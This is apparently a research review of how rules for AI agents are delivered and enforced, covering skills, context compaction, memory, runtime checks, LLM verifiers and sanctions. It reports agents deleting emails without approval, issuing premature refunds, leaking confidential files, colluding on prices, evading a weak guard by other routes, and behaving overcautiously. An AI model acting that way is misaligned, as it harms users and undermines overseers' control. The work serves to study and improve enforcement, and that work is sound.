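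Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reports on opshin, a compiler project whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 without it, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, by contrast, removing the section on testing from generated files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the lesser-known projects and 16% on the popular ones.

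Khatri suggests instead that the two earlier studies disagree because they used agents from different families. Khatri says Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude, but only one of their four models was a Claude model.

### Curated and self-written skills

Skills have produced much larger gains. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired 87 tasks, from flood analysis to financial filings, with skills that people had selected for them. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, although results were worse with skills on 13 of the tasks.

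These gains are probably larger than a typical developer would see. Reviewers rejected proposed tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter by quality score, averaging 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for skills in general.

The individual tasks suggest that most of the benefit came from the information in the skills. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Those without the skill improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with the skill, which named the standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the exact function calls for it. The same text in a prompt would presumably have helped too, but no agent received it that way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not control for the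 added length. A skill can also include a ready-to-run script, which is harder to replace with prompt text because the agent would have to copy the code out before using it.

They also tested skills that the model wrote for itself. One session studied the task and wrote the skills, and a new session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
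|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that models wrote for themselves did worse than no skills at all, and bad instructions were only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, the session that wrote the skills shared a single run with the session that followed, and on at least one task, writing the skills used up the run before the second session had produced anything.

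Bad content did contribute. On a task about a 3D scan, the agent firmly stated in its self-written skill that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. Even this example is less clear, though, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the self-written text's quality from the effects of the agent failing to read it or spending time writing it.

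### The same content, delivered differently

Testing agents with and without certain content can't show where that content should be kept. Dong and colleagues have designed an experiment that at least separates the effect of a skill's content from the difficulty of finding the right skill. Agents will work with no skill, with one that a person picked for the task, or with a whole library to choose from. The evaluation is still in progress, and none of its conditions puts the skill's text directly in the prompt.

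Khatri's study comes closest to comparing the same content inside and outside the prompt. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects, three times each. One version of each agent had no instruction file, one had the whole AGENTS.md in its prompt, and one had a short hint in its prompt to consult a folder of project notes, which it could open at any time.

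| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Notes opened on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The success rates are nearly the same, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. On most tasks, an agent either always succeeded or always failed, regardless of version. The near-misses came from programming mistakes rather than missing facts about the project, so rearranging the file was unlikely to fix them.

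The content also differed in two of the three projects, where the notes were about 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md. In the third, opshin, both contained the same text of about 250 words. Claude Code took an average of 2,066 seconds with that text in its prompt, 2,032 when it opened the text on demand, and 2,689 without it. Having the information seems to have saved time, while the way it was provided made almost no difference. However, this comparison covers only five tasks and concerns speed rather than reliability.

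Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, found a much bigger difference between ways of delivering documentation. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* deserves some caution because it is the company's report on its own product. The tasks required Next.js 16 features that were too new for the model to have learned in training. Without documentation, the agent passed 53% of the tests. With the documentation available as a skill, it still passed 53%, and in 56% of cases it never opened the skill. With an added instruction in AGENTS.md to use the skill, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time and passed 79%.

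Vercel then replaced the skill with an 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md, which listed where to find each page of the documentation on disk. The agent passed every test. The index was always in the agent's context, so the agent didn't have to decide whether documentation might be relevant, only which page to open. But the index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned in training, and this may account for some of the gain.

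Vercel doesn't state how many tests there were, but the pass rates are all consistent with 19. If there were 19, the agent passed all of them with the index and 15 with the skill and instructions. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The improvement from 10 passes without documentation to 19 with the index is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that again compares having information with lacking it.

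The wording of the instruction mattered as well. When Vercel told the agent that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and missed relevant parts of the project. On one test, it wrote the page correctly but left out a required configuration change. When Vercel told it to explore the project before using the skill, it got both right.

The results from Vercel and from Li and colleagues on whether agents find skills are less contradictory than they look. Agents in SkillsBench usually opened the curated skills, but those skills were for specialised tasks that the models often couldn't do without help. A Next.js developer's request, by contrast, looks familiar, so an agent may not realise that its knowledge is out of date. Similarly, an agent that thinks it knows how refunds work has little reason to check the shop's refund rule. Rules like this are safer if they, or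 at least a pointer to them, are in text that the harness always loads.

### Rules that disappear from long sessions

The rules discussed so far stayed available throughout the task, but in a long session they may not. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness asks a model to summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model can no longer see it. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from the weakening of a rule that is still present in a long context.

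In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, reported that an email agent had deleted messages from Yue's inbox despite an instruction to wait for approval. Yue attributed the deletions to compaction dropping the instruction. This single incident can't establish the cause, because nobody can rerun it with the instruction kept.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested in a controlled experiment whether an agent still obeyed an instruction after its conversation was compacted. The agent, running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted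 some afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused many of the deletions, since only the reminder changed. The rise from 0 to 30 is harder to interpret because the message to continue also arrived only after compaction, and the agent may have taken it as permission to delete.

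Repeating the rule didn't stop every deletion. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the rule doesn't correct such a summary, so the agent still has conflicting descriptions of its task.

In a larger set of tests, with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models writing the summaries were fairly small. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% on some material but as few as 6.7% on other material. Telling the summarising model to preserve constraints helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in long chats. A separate step that extracted the user's constraints and attached them to the finished summary worked best, keeping over 90%. Models then complied with the constraints in 93% to 96% of test questions.

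Stronger models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on long tasks, such as rebuilding a program without seeing its code. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth.

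For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test, scores hardly changed when they compacted earlier and more often. An agent can reread its own code from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation, so a benchmark that measures only success would miss the loss of those rules. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

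This argument favours external structures only over rules given in conversation. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the harness put each summary in a fresh context together with the system prompt. Had the three rules been in the system prompt, they would have survived every compaction. The shop's refund rule would also survive in a static prompt that the harness supplies at every step. Claude Code protects its main project file in much the same way, by rereading it after compaction.

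Saving text outside the prompt isn't enough if nothing brings it back into the agent's context. Salle and colleagues also tried writing the entire conversation to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores measure task performance rather than compliance, and each task had only two runs per setup, but nothing in these results suggests that saving the conversation to a file works as well as reminding the agent.

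An external structure is more useful for rules that nobody knew in advance. A static prompt cannot include an instruction that a customer gives halfway through a conversation, such as "don't send anything to my old address". Software can preserve the instruction by extracting it and supplying it at every later step. Adding it to the system prompt would also work, so the advantage comes from capturing the rule and continuing to supply it, wherever the software stores it.

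### From one session to the next

A new session normally starts without the previous conversation. Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent on Monday that a batch of kettles is faulty and that customers who bought one can have a refund straight away. On Tuesday, the agent will still offer a credit first unless a person or program has saved the exception. Developers can add such exceptions to an instruction file. Dong and colleagues note that Claude Code also saves notes that the agent writes for itself and loads them in later sessions.

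Comparing such an agent with one that starts blank would again measure the value of information. A fair comparison would use a prompt that the manager had updated on Monday evening. Both agents would then know about the kettles, and the remaining advantage of automatic memory would be that nobody has to remember to make the update. That matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the model follows stored rules more reliably.

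Memory can also distort other experiments. Dong and colleagues point out that if an agent can read notes from its first attempt during its second, the attempts are no longer independent. The agent might then look consistent because it copied its earlier answer. Dong and colleagues therefore designed their experiment to run every skill condition with memory off and again with memory on.

Saved decisions can do harm when circumstances change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that memory stores which only added entries did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed. Stores that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. In the shop, the note about faulty kettles should lapse when the batch is gone, or the agent will keep giving refunds that the rule no longer allows.

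Software that condenses memories can cause a similar problem by dropping the limits on a decision. For example, "Refund these kettles without a credit if the manager approves" might become "refund these kettles without a credit". The review reports this kind of loss in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

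## Does an outside check add anything to a rule the model has been told?

An outside check blocks any forbidden action it covers, even when the model ignores the rule, which no prompt can guarantee. How much this improves an agent depends on how often the model would have broken the rule and whether the agent can still finish the task after an action is blocked. In experiments, checks have stopped nearly all the violations within their scope. But one detailed prompt also eliminated violations, and the effect of checks on the number of tasks completed has ranged from a useful gain to a large loss.

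### Changing the odds and deciding the outcome

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the difference formally. They treat an agent's work as a path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. When the agent proposes a new action, a policy function takes four inputs and returns the probability that carrying out the action would break a particular rule:

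π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared records) → a number from 0 to 1

The shared records hold facts that no single agent's path contains, such as what another agent has read. Software between the agent and its tools then allows the action, stops it or asks a person. For most practical rules, the function only needs to return 0 or 1. For the online shop's rule, it returns 1 if the proposed action is a refund and the path contains no credit offer for that order, and 0 otherwise.

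A prompt doesn't evaluate actions in this way; it changes which actions the model is likely to propose. Telling the model to offer a credit first might reduce premature refunds from one complaint in five to one in fifty, but when the model does propose one, the refund still goes through. Access control, such as taking the refund tool away, does stop actions, but it ignores the path that led to them, so it would also stop refunds to customers who had already turned down a credit. Kaptein and colleagues point out that if the agent can choose whether to consult the check, the check only makes compliance more likely, as a prompt does.

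The paper contains no experiment, but this point doesn't need one because it follows from where the software is placed. It holds only if the agent has no other route to the action, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that can write and run code, for example, might call the payment system directly.

The rate of violations that take effect is then a product:

realised violations = attempted violations × share of attempts that the check misses

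A prompt alone can reduce violations only by reducing how often the model attempts them, because nothing blocks the attempts that remain. An outside check blocks some of those attempts. If a prompt cuts attempted violations from 20% of complaints to 2%, and a check misses one attempt in ten, the violations that get through fall to 0.2% of complaints.

That example assumes that the check is as likely to catch the rare violations a model attempts despite a good prompt as it is to catch ordinary ones. This may be optimistic, because a check's misses tend to cluster. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. In its retail test, 40 violations got past the check, and 21 of them fell under two clauses missing from the compiled version.

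A check could avoid all violations by refusing everything, but the agent would then do no useful work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define the goal as maximising usefulness while keeping violations below a limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification, verification and enforcement methods, draws a similar distinction: a system can successfully block individual unsafe actions without ensuring that the agent completes the task safely. Compliant completion therefore needs a formula of its own:

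compliant completion = (1 − a) × s + a × (1 − m) × r

Here a is the share of runs in which the agent attempts a violation, s is the completion rate in the other runs, m is the share of attempts the check misses, and r is the share of refusals after which the agent still finishes the task properly.

Suppose the shop's agent attempts a premature refund in 20% of complaints and properly completes 95% of the rest.

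| Arrangement (invented figures) | Realised violations | Compliant completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20% | 76% |
| Perfect check, agent never recovers | 0% | 76% |
| Perfect check, agent recovers from 90% of refusals | 0% | 94% |

A perfect check raises compliant completion only if the agent recovers after a refusal. Without recovery, the check just turns violations into unfinished complaints, which leaves compliant completion unchanged. In this simple model, a check can lower compliant completion only if it refuses actions it should have allowed or makes the agent worse at everything else.

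### Two ways to reach zero

Abdullah X's delegation experiment recorded attempted violations, realised violations and compliant completions separately. In it, a planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha, has a confidential file and needs a specialist for its task. Alpha has a specialist, but one at another organisation, Beta, may produce a more valuable result. The agent must not send the file to Beta unless it gets approval or, in some scenarios, sanitises the file in an authorised way.

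The simulation scored Beta's work at 10 points, or 9 with approval. Staying inside Alpha scored 10 points in the easiest version and 8, 5 and 2 in harder ones. Agents without any rule never sent the file out improperly when staying inside Alpha scored 10, but they did so in 20.8% of episodes when it scored 2. Each agent could take up to six actions and could try something else after a refusal.

| Version (384 episodes each) | Realised violations | Compliant completions |
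|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Weaker guard | 22 | 358 |
| Stronger guard | 0 | 367 |

Replacing the brief rule in the prompt with the detailed one reduced violations from 27 to 0 without an outside check. Each episode with the brief rule has a counterpart with the detailed one, and in all 27 pairs that differ, the detailed rule had fewer violations. If the pairs were independent, an exact test would give p = 2 × 0.5²⁷, or about 0.000000015. They aren't fully independent, but luck is still a very unlikely explanation.

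The two prompts differ in content as well as style. The detailed prompt lists ways of changing a file, such as summarising or translating it, that don't lift the restriction. It also tells the agent to use the internal route or ask for approval instead. Adding text doesn't always help, though. There were seven violations with the prompt that also stated the file's original permission, compared with none (p ≈ 0.016 by the same test).

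No violations occurred with either the detailed prompt or the stronger guard. Agents given the detailed prompt never attempted one. Agents under the stronger guard attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them all. Agents without a rule committed violations in 46 episodes, so the guard left attempts roughly unchanged.

An outside check is unreliable if its information is wrong. The weaker guard relied on a record that could change during the episode. Agents attempted violations in 46 episodes, and the guard failed to stop them in 22. The detailed prompt did much better.

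A separate test with reworded tasks gives weak evidence that the stronger guard holds up better than the prompt. The violation rate was 25.0% without a rule, 1.7% with the detailed prompt and 0% with the stronger guard. If the four versions tested had equal numbers of episodes, 1.7% is 5 out of 288, and the same paired test gives p ≈ 0.06 for five violations against none.

The detailed prompt also seems to have made agents too cautious. On a combined measure of task value and friction, agents with that prompt averaged 6.24 points, compared with 6.78 for agents with the stronger guard. They completed almost as many tasks, and the deductions for friction are too small to explain the gap, so they must have chosen less valuable routes, probably because they had been told to use an internal route whenever a compliant one was available. Agents with the guard were freer to seek approval for the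 external route, which was usually worth more.

Abdullah X declines to rank prompts against code, because the prompts and guards came with different information. The experiment also didn't combine the detailed prompt with the stronger guard, but the guard would have had nothing to stop, because agents with that prompt attempted no violations. Measuring what a check adds to a rule requires a model that has been told the rule and still sometimes breaks it.

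### The same policy with and without a check

Stettler and colleagues met that requirement in a test that closely resembles the shop's refund rule. They work for Skilder, which makes the product they tested, so they had an interest in the result. In the test, an important customer has had an outage and wants money back. Company policy requires the agent to confirm what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50% service credit. It may refund up to $500 only after the customer has declined both offers.

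Every agent had to fetch this policy with the same tool and received the same text. Six models attempted each test five times, so each version had 30 trials. One interface listed all the tools from the start. With Skilder's own interface, the agent first chose a role, such as support, and then received the tools for that role. (A third arrangement, in which a coordinator delegated to specialist agents, did much worse, and Stettler and colleagues never added the check to it.)

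Agents didn't always follow the policy after fetching it. In Scenario 11, the agents only had to carry out the first remedy, an extension. They succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with all the tools listed and in 19 with Skilder's interface, although all but one had fetched the policy. Often an agent told the customer about the extension but never called the tool that records the offer. In Scenario 12, the customer declined the extension and demanded a refund. The agents handled this properly in 20 trials with all the tools listed and in 19 with Skilder's interface.

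Scenario 13 continued to the point where a refund was allowed. In some versions, Stettler and colleagues added a check there that blocked the refund until the records showed a ticket, an extension offer and a credit offer.

| Interface | Check | Premature refunds | Trials with a refused refund | Refused, then valid refund | Completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools listed | No | 9 of 30 | – | – | 20 of 30 |
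| All tools listed | Yes | 0 of 30 | 8 | 6 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder | No | 5 of 30 | – | – | 25 of 30 |
| Skilder | Yes | 0 of 30 | 12 | 8 | 24 of 30 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the outcomes at least this unevenly between two groups.

| Effect of adding the check | All tools listed | Skilder |
|---|---|---|
| Premature refunds | 9 → 0 (p ≈ 0.002) | 5 → 0 (p ≈ 0.05) |
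| Completed properly | 20 → 27 (p ≈ 0.06) | 25 → 24 (p = 1.0) |

With the check, premature refunds fell from 14 to 0 across both interfaces (p ≈ 0.00005). This was expected, because the check refused exactly what the scorer counted as premature. The number of refusals is more informative. Agents that had just read the policy still attempted a premature refund in 20 of 60 trials, so the check did add something to the rule for these models.

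Some of those attempts may have been less serious than they sound. Both the scorer and the check counted only recorded offers, and the agents in Scenario 11 sometimes made an offer in words without recording it. The check would then have refused the refund even though the customer had heard the offer. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether the company needs the record.

The effect on completed tasks is less clear. With the check, proper completions rose from 45 to 51 out of 60 across the two interfaces, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. When all the tools were listed and there was no check, premature refunds accounted for up to nine of the ten failures. The check gave agents a chance to correct such mistakes, and they did so in six of the eight trials with a refusal.

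Agents using Skilder's interface had less to gain from the check, since only five of their trials had failed without it. They also attempted a premature refund in 12 trials with the check and 5 without it (p ≈ 0.08). A refusal comes after the first attempt in a trial and can't have caused it, so unless the agents knew about the check beforehand, the difference is most likely due to chance. In four of those 12 trials, the agent never reached a valid refund.

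Another of their tests shows how a check can get credit for the effect of instructions. A customer demands a $1,200 refund, but support staff may refund only $500 and must pass the request on. When agents had all the tools listed and no limit on the refund tool, they issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder's interface, which enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through. But only one attempt above the limit reached the check, so nearly all of the difference must have come from what the agents had read. The Skilder agents had instructions for the support role, while the others had only a generic prompt and the tool descriptions.

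In nine trials, the Skilder agents also issued a $500 refund that the customer hadn't asked for. This was the wrong response, but the check allowed it because the amount was within the limit.

### A verifier that reads the conversation

The checks described so far are short programs. Kang and colleagues instead built PolicyGuard, which uses a second copy of the model as the verifier. Before the agent changes a booking or sends compensation, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being called, then approves the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing. They compared PolicyGuard with an agent that had no verifier and with ToolGuard, an earlier system that uses small Python programs to check the details of each call. The agent had the airline's policy in its system prompt in every version.

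Three models attempted each of 50 tasks four times, giving 150 combinations of task and model. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 72 of these combinations and make a change in the other 78.

| | No verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 72% | 56% | 75% |
| Success on all four attempts | 83 of 150 | 77 of 150 | 98 of 150 |
| – where the agent should refuse | 59 of 72 | 64 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
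| – where the agent should make a change | 24 of 78 | 13 of 78 | 26 of 78 |

PolicyGuard raised average success by only about 3 points, but it raised the rate of success on all four attempts by 10. It succeeded on all four attempts in 20 combinations where the agent without a verifier didn't, and the reverse happened in 5. An exact test gives p ≈ 0.004, though this somewhat overstates the evidence because the same 50 tasks appear three times. Almost all of the improvement came from requests that the agent should refuse. There was no real difference on the other tasks (26 against 24).

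ToolGuard made agents better at refusing but worse at everything else. On tasks that required a change, it blocked 76% of the changes agents attempted, while PolicyGuard blocked 45%. Many of these blocks may have been correct at the time, since an agent may try to book a flight before the customer has agreed. But ToolGuard can't check whether they have.

Kang and colleagues prove that a check that sees only the call can't reliably enforce a rule that depends on anything else. If one customer confirms a booking and another doesn't, the agent may make an identical call in both cases. The check must then allow both or block both, so it gets one wrong. They classify 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy as depending on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. When a version of their verifier without a checklist couldn't read the conversation, agents succeeded in none of 104 runs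 that required a change, compared with 27 of 104 when it could. Kaptein and colleagues' policy function includes the path for the same reason.

Reading the conversation also exposes the verifier to false claims. In one test, simulated customers insisted that a supervisor had already approved their request. PolicyGuard's agent still refused every time on 21 of 24 tasks, compared with all 24 without the false claim. The agent without a verifier did so on 18 tasks in both cases. The verifier's instructions helped by telling it to trust what tools return over what customers say.

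Unlike a program, a verifier of this kind can misjudge a case that its rules cover. Kaptein and colleagues want policy functions to be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce every decision, and they would treat a call to another model as one more step in the path. PolicyGuard approved two invalid calls. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card covered the price, and the other was for a flight that didn't exist. The airline's own system rejected both. Ordinary software often has built-in checks like the airline's, which further reduce the share of attempts that take effect.

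Some of PolicyGuard's advantage may come from its checklist, because the plain agent had the policy but never saw the checklist. The self-review version mentioned earlier, which had the checklist but no separate verifier, helps to test this. Kang and colleagues ran it on GPT 5.4 only:

| Version | Tasks with four successes out of four |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 23 of 50 |
| Separate verifier without the checklist | 24 of 50 |
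| Self-review with the checklist | 25 of 50 |
| Separate verifier with the checklist | 29 of 50 |

One would expect this order if the checklist and the separate verifier each helped, but the numbers are too small to establish that they did. The full system beat self-review by four tasks. Even if the full system had won every task on which the two differed, the p-value would be 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125.

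The gains were also much smaller outside the airline tasks. With the same model, the number of tasks with four successes rose from 68 to 69 out of 114 in retail and from 22 to 23 out of 114 in telecommunications. The telecommunications agents had plenty of room to improve, so the verifier evidently didn't address most of the reasons they failed.

### After a refusal

How much a check raises or lowers the number of completed tasks depends heavily on what the agent does after a refusal. In Abdullah X's experiment, agents went on to finish the task properly in 44 of the 51 episodes in which the stronger guard refused something. If each refusal had ended the episode, compliant completions would have fallen from 367 to 323, fewer than the 332 that agents managed with no rule.

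Agents recovered less often after the weaker guard refused an action, doing so in 22 of 32 episodes. In eight of the other ten, the agent went on to commit a violation that the guard failed to catch. An agent that is refused one route may find another that the check doesn't cover. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated.

Refusing an agent's calls seems to lower task success less when the refusals come with an explanation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a check whose policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, on τ²-bench. Agents without the check made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database. The check stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them took effect. Agents succeeded on 72.7% of tasks without the check, 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation, and 68.9% when they didn't. The drop with explained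 refusals could be chance (p = 0.21), but the drop with unexplained ones probably isn't (p = 0.007).

The calls that went through without the check are a better guide to how much there was to prevent than the 1,702 stopped calls. That count covers two versions of the check, and an agent that repeats a refused call may add to it several times, so it doesn't equal the number of harms avoided.

Feedback also seems to have helped PolicyGuard. On tasks that required a change, PolicyGuard added about 3 turns to the conversation on average, and ToolGuard added about 5. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to error messages. ToolGuard's were fixed and led agents to retry blindly, while PolicyGuard's named the missing step. But feedback doesn't help when the verifier is wrong. On one task, the verifier rejected the customer's reply, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because it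 wasn't the single word "yes". The agent succeeded on one of four attempts with the verifier and on all four without one.

A check can improve task success when mistakes are hard to undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines this using short programs that compare a proposed call with the customer's records. If an agent cancels the wrong reservation, it may be unable to restore the original state, in which case the task has already failed. A check that blocks the cancellation leaves the agent able to do the right thing, so it improves both compliance and task success. *NOMOS* reports a similar gain on airline tasks, and the gain was larger when agents had to succeed several times in a row. On retail tasks, success fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

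Benchmarks of this kind may understate the value of checks. τ²-bench mainly scores the final database, which doesn't show whether the customer agreed to a change before the agent made it. An agent that skips the confirmation but makes the right change still gets full marks. Yet in *NOMOS*, the rule requiring the customer's confirmation accounted for 61% of refusals on airline tasks and 84% on retail tasks. Enforcing this rule can lower the score when the agent doesn't recover from a refusal, and the benchmark gives no credit for the confirmations the check secures.

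Kang and colleagues found that, on tasks that required a change, agents without a verifier skipped a required lookup before 15% to 34% of their changes, depending on the model. With PolicyGuard, the range was 4% to 29%.

### Penalties instead of refusals

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market experiment tests an external structure that usually allows the forbidden act and penalizes it afterwards. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly choose how much of two products to make. Prices fall when the firms produce more. The firms can't communicate, but each can see past prices and quantities. Without any agreement, they can learn to make one product each and charge more for it.

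Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The rating depended on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what would be expected from independent competitors. Some firms had no rule. Others had a rule in their prompt every round that banned coordination, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third version, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and occasionally a suspension.

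| | No rule | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 45 of 90 | 40 of 90 | 5 of 90 |

The sanctions reduced the mean rating in all six combinations of models. If each rating had been equally likely to rise or fall, all six would have moved the same way one time in 32 (p ≈ 0.03), which is the lowest p-value that six combinations can give. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, since a difference as large as 45 against 40 would arise by chance more than half the time.

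Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition from the economics of deterrence. A firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the program detects the collusion and acts, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $400 and a sanction costs $1,000, the program has to act at least 40% of the time. The gain and the probability must cover the same period. The paper defines Δπ per round but p over a longer monitoring window, so if the window lasts five rounds, the firm's gain is closer to $2,000 and a $1,000 sanction can't deter it.

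A prohibition with no penalty makes S zero, so it can't deter such a firm when collusion is profitable. But models don't only maximise profit. In Abdullah X's experiment, agents with the detailed prompt gave up points to follow a rule that carried no penalty. The deterrence condition can therefore explain why fines worked, but it doesn't show that written rules must fail. In the market experiment, the prompt also told each firm to maximise its long-run profit, which conflicted with the prohibition. The prohibition warned that regulators might be watching, but firms that ignored it faced no consequences.

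Warnings and fines don't block anything, so the share missed in the formula for realised violations stays at 100%. They work by reducing attempts, as a prompt does. The 12 suspensions did block actions, by forcing a firm's output to zero, but they were rare compared with the 303 warnings and 427 fines. The experiment therefore provides evidence that consequences can change what an agent tries to do, but little evidence about whether a check should refuse actions.

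Even that conclusion is less secure than it looks from the numbers, because the firms facing sanctions also received more information. Every round, their prompt contained a new notice with the firm's current status, any penalties so far, the other firm's status, and advice to diversify across products and avoid dividing the market. A firm under penalty could read, for example, that it was losing 100% of its profits and needed two clean rounds for relief. The firms with the written prohibition got the same general text each time, which didn't tell them whether their own behaviour broke the rule.

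A firm might have changed course because of the fine, the advice, or being told for the first time that its behaviour counted as collusion. The prohibition isn't an equivalent prompt, so the comparison can't show that rules work better outside the prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tuned the sanctions in trial runs before the main experiment and describe no similar effort for the prohibition. A better prohibition might have worked, given that violations fell from 27 to none in Abdullah X's experiment.

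The program that imposed the sanctions monitored specialisation and market concentration, the same signs used to rate collusion. Firms could therefore improve their rating by avoiding just those signs. Total profits were 16% lower than for firms that had no rule, which is consistent with less collusion, but fines may account for some of the difference.

The experiment would be much more informative with two more versions, one that sends the notices without collecting fines and one that collects the fines without sending notices. If notices alone reduced collusion as much as notices and fines together, the useful part of the external structure would be timely feedback, which reaches the model as text. If the fines were necessary, the external structure would be adding something that a written rule can't supply.

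## Does the benefit remain as models become more capable?

An external structure that only supplies text tends to help less as models improve, because a model that already follows a rule gains little from seeing it at a better moment. A runtime check that covers every route to an action gives the same guarantee with any model, although it has fewer violations to stop when the model is better. Tests on several models mostly fit this pattern, but some strong models took harmful actions that weaker ones refused. Few studies ran enough trials per model to measure how fast the benefit shrinks.

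### Three claims about capability

People who call the benefit "independent of model capability" could mean three different things.

Those who say the benefit remains may mean that keeping rules and knowledge in a structure outside the prompt helps even when the model stays the same. Testing this requires running the same model with the structure and with an equivalent prompt. Guan and colleagues attempted this in a controlled experiment. A positive result would show that the gain didn't come from switching to a better model, but it wouldn't show whether the next model would still need the structure.

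They may mean that the structure helps every model equally. This requires at least two models, each run with and without the structure on the same tasks. The quantity to estimate is the interaction between structure and model, which is a difference of differences:

interaction = (strong model's score with structure − its score with the prompt) − (weak model's score with structure − its score with the prompt)

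An interaction of zero means both models gained the same amount, and a negative interaction means the stronger model gained less. Estimating an interaction can take hundreds of runs per version.

Or they may mean that a weaker model with the structure can replace a stronger model without it. This is the claim that matters most to a company that wants to save money. It calls for a direct comparison of those two agents and a margin chosen in advance, because a small experiment that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good. If both agents succeed about 90% of the time, showing that the weaker model is no more than 5 points worse takes roughly

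n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 565 runs per agent

The experiment should also include the stronger model with the structure. If that agent does better still, the company may prefer to pay for it.

### When both models halve their failures

Suppose a structure raises a weaker model's success rate from 60% to 80% and a stronger model's from 96% to 98%. The stronger model gains only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the weaker one, but the failure rate halves for both.

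| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in success rate | 20 points | 2 points |
| Share of failures removed | half | half |
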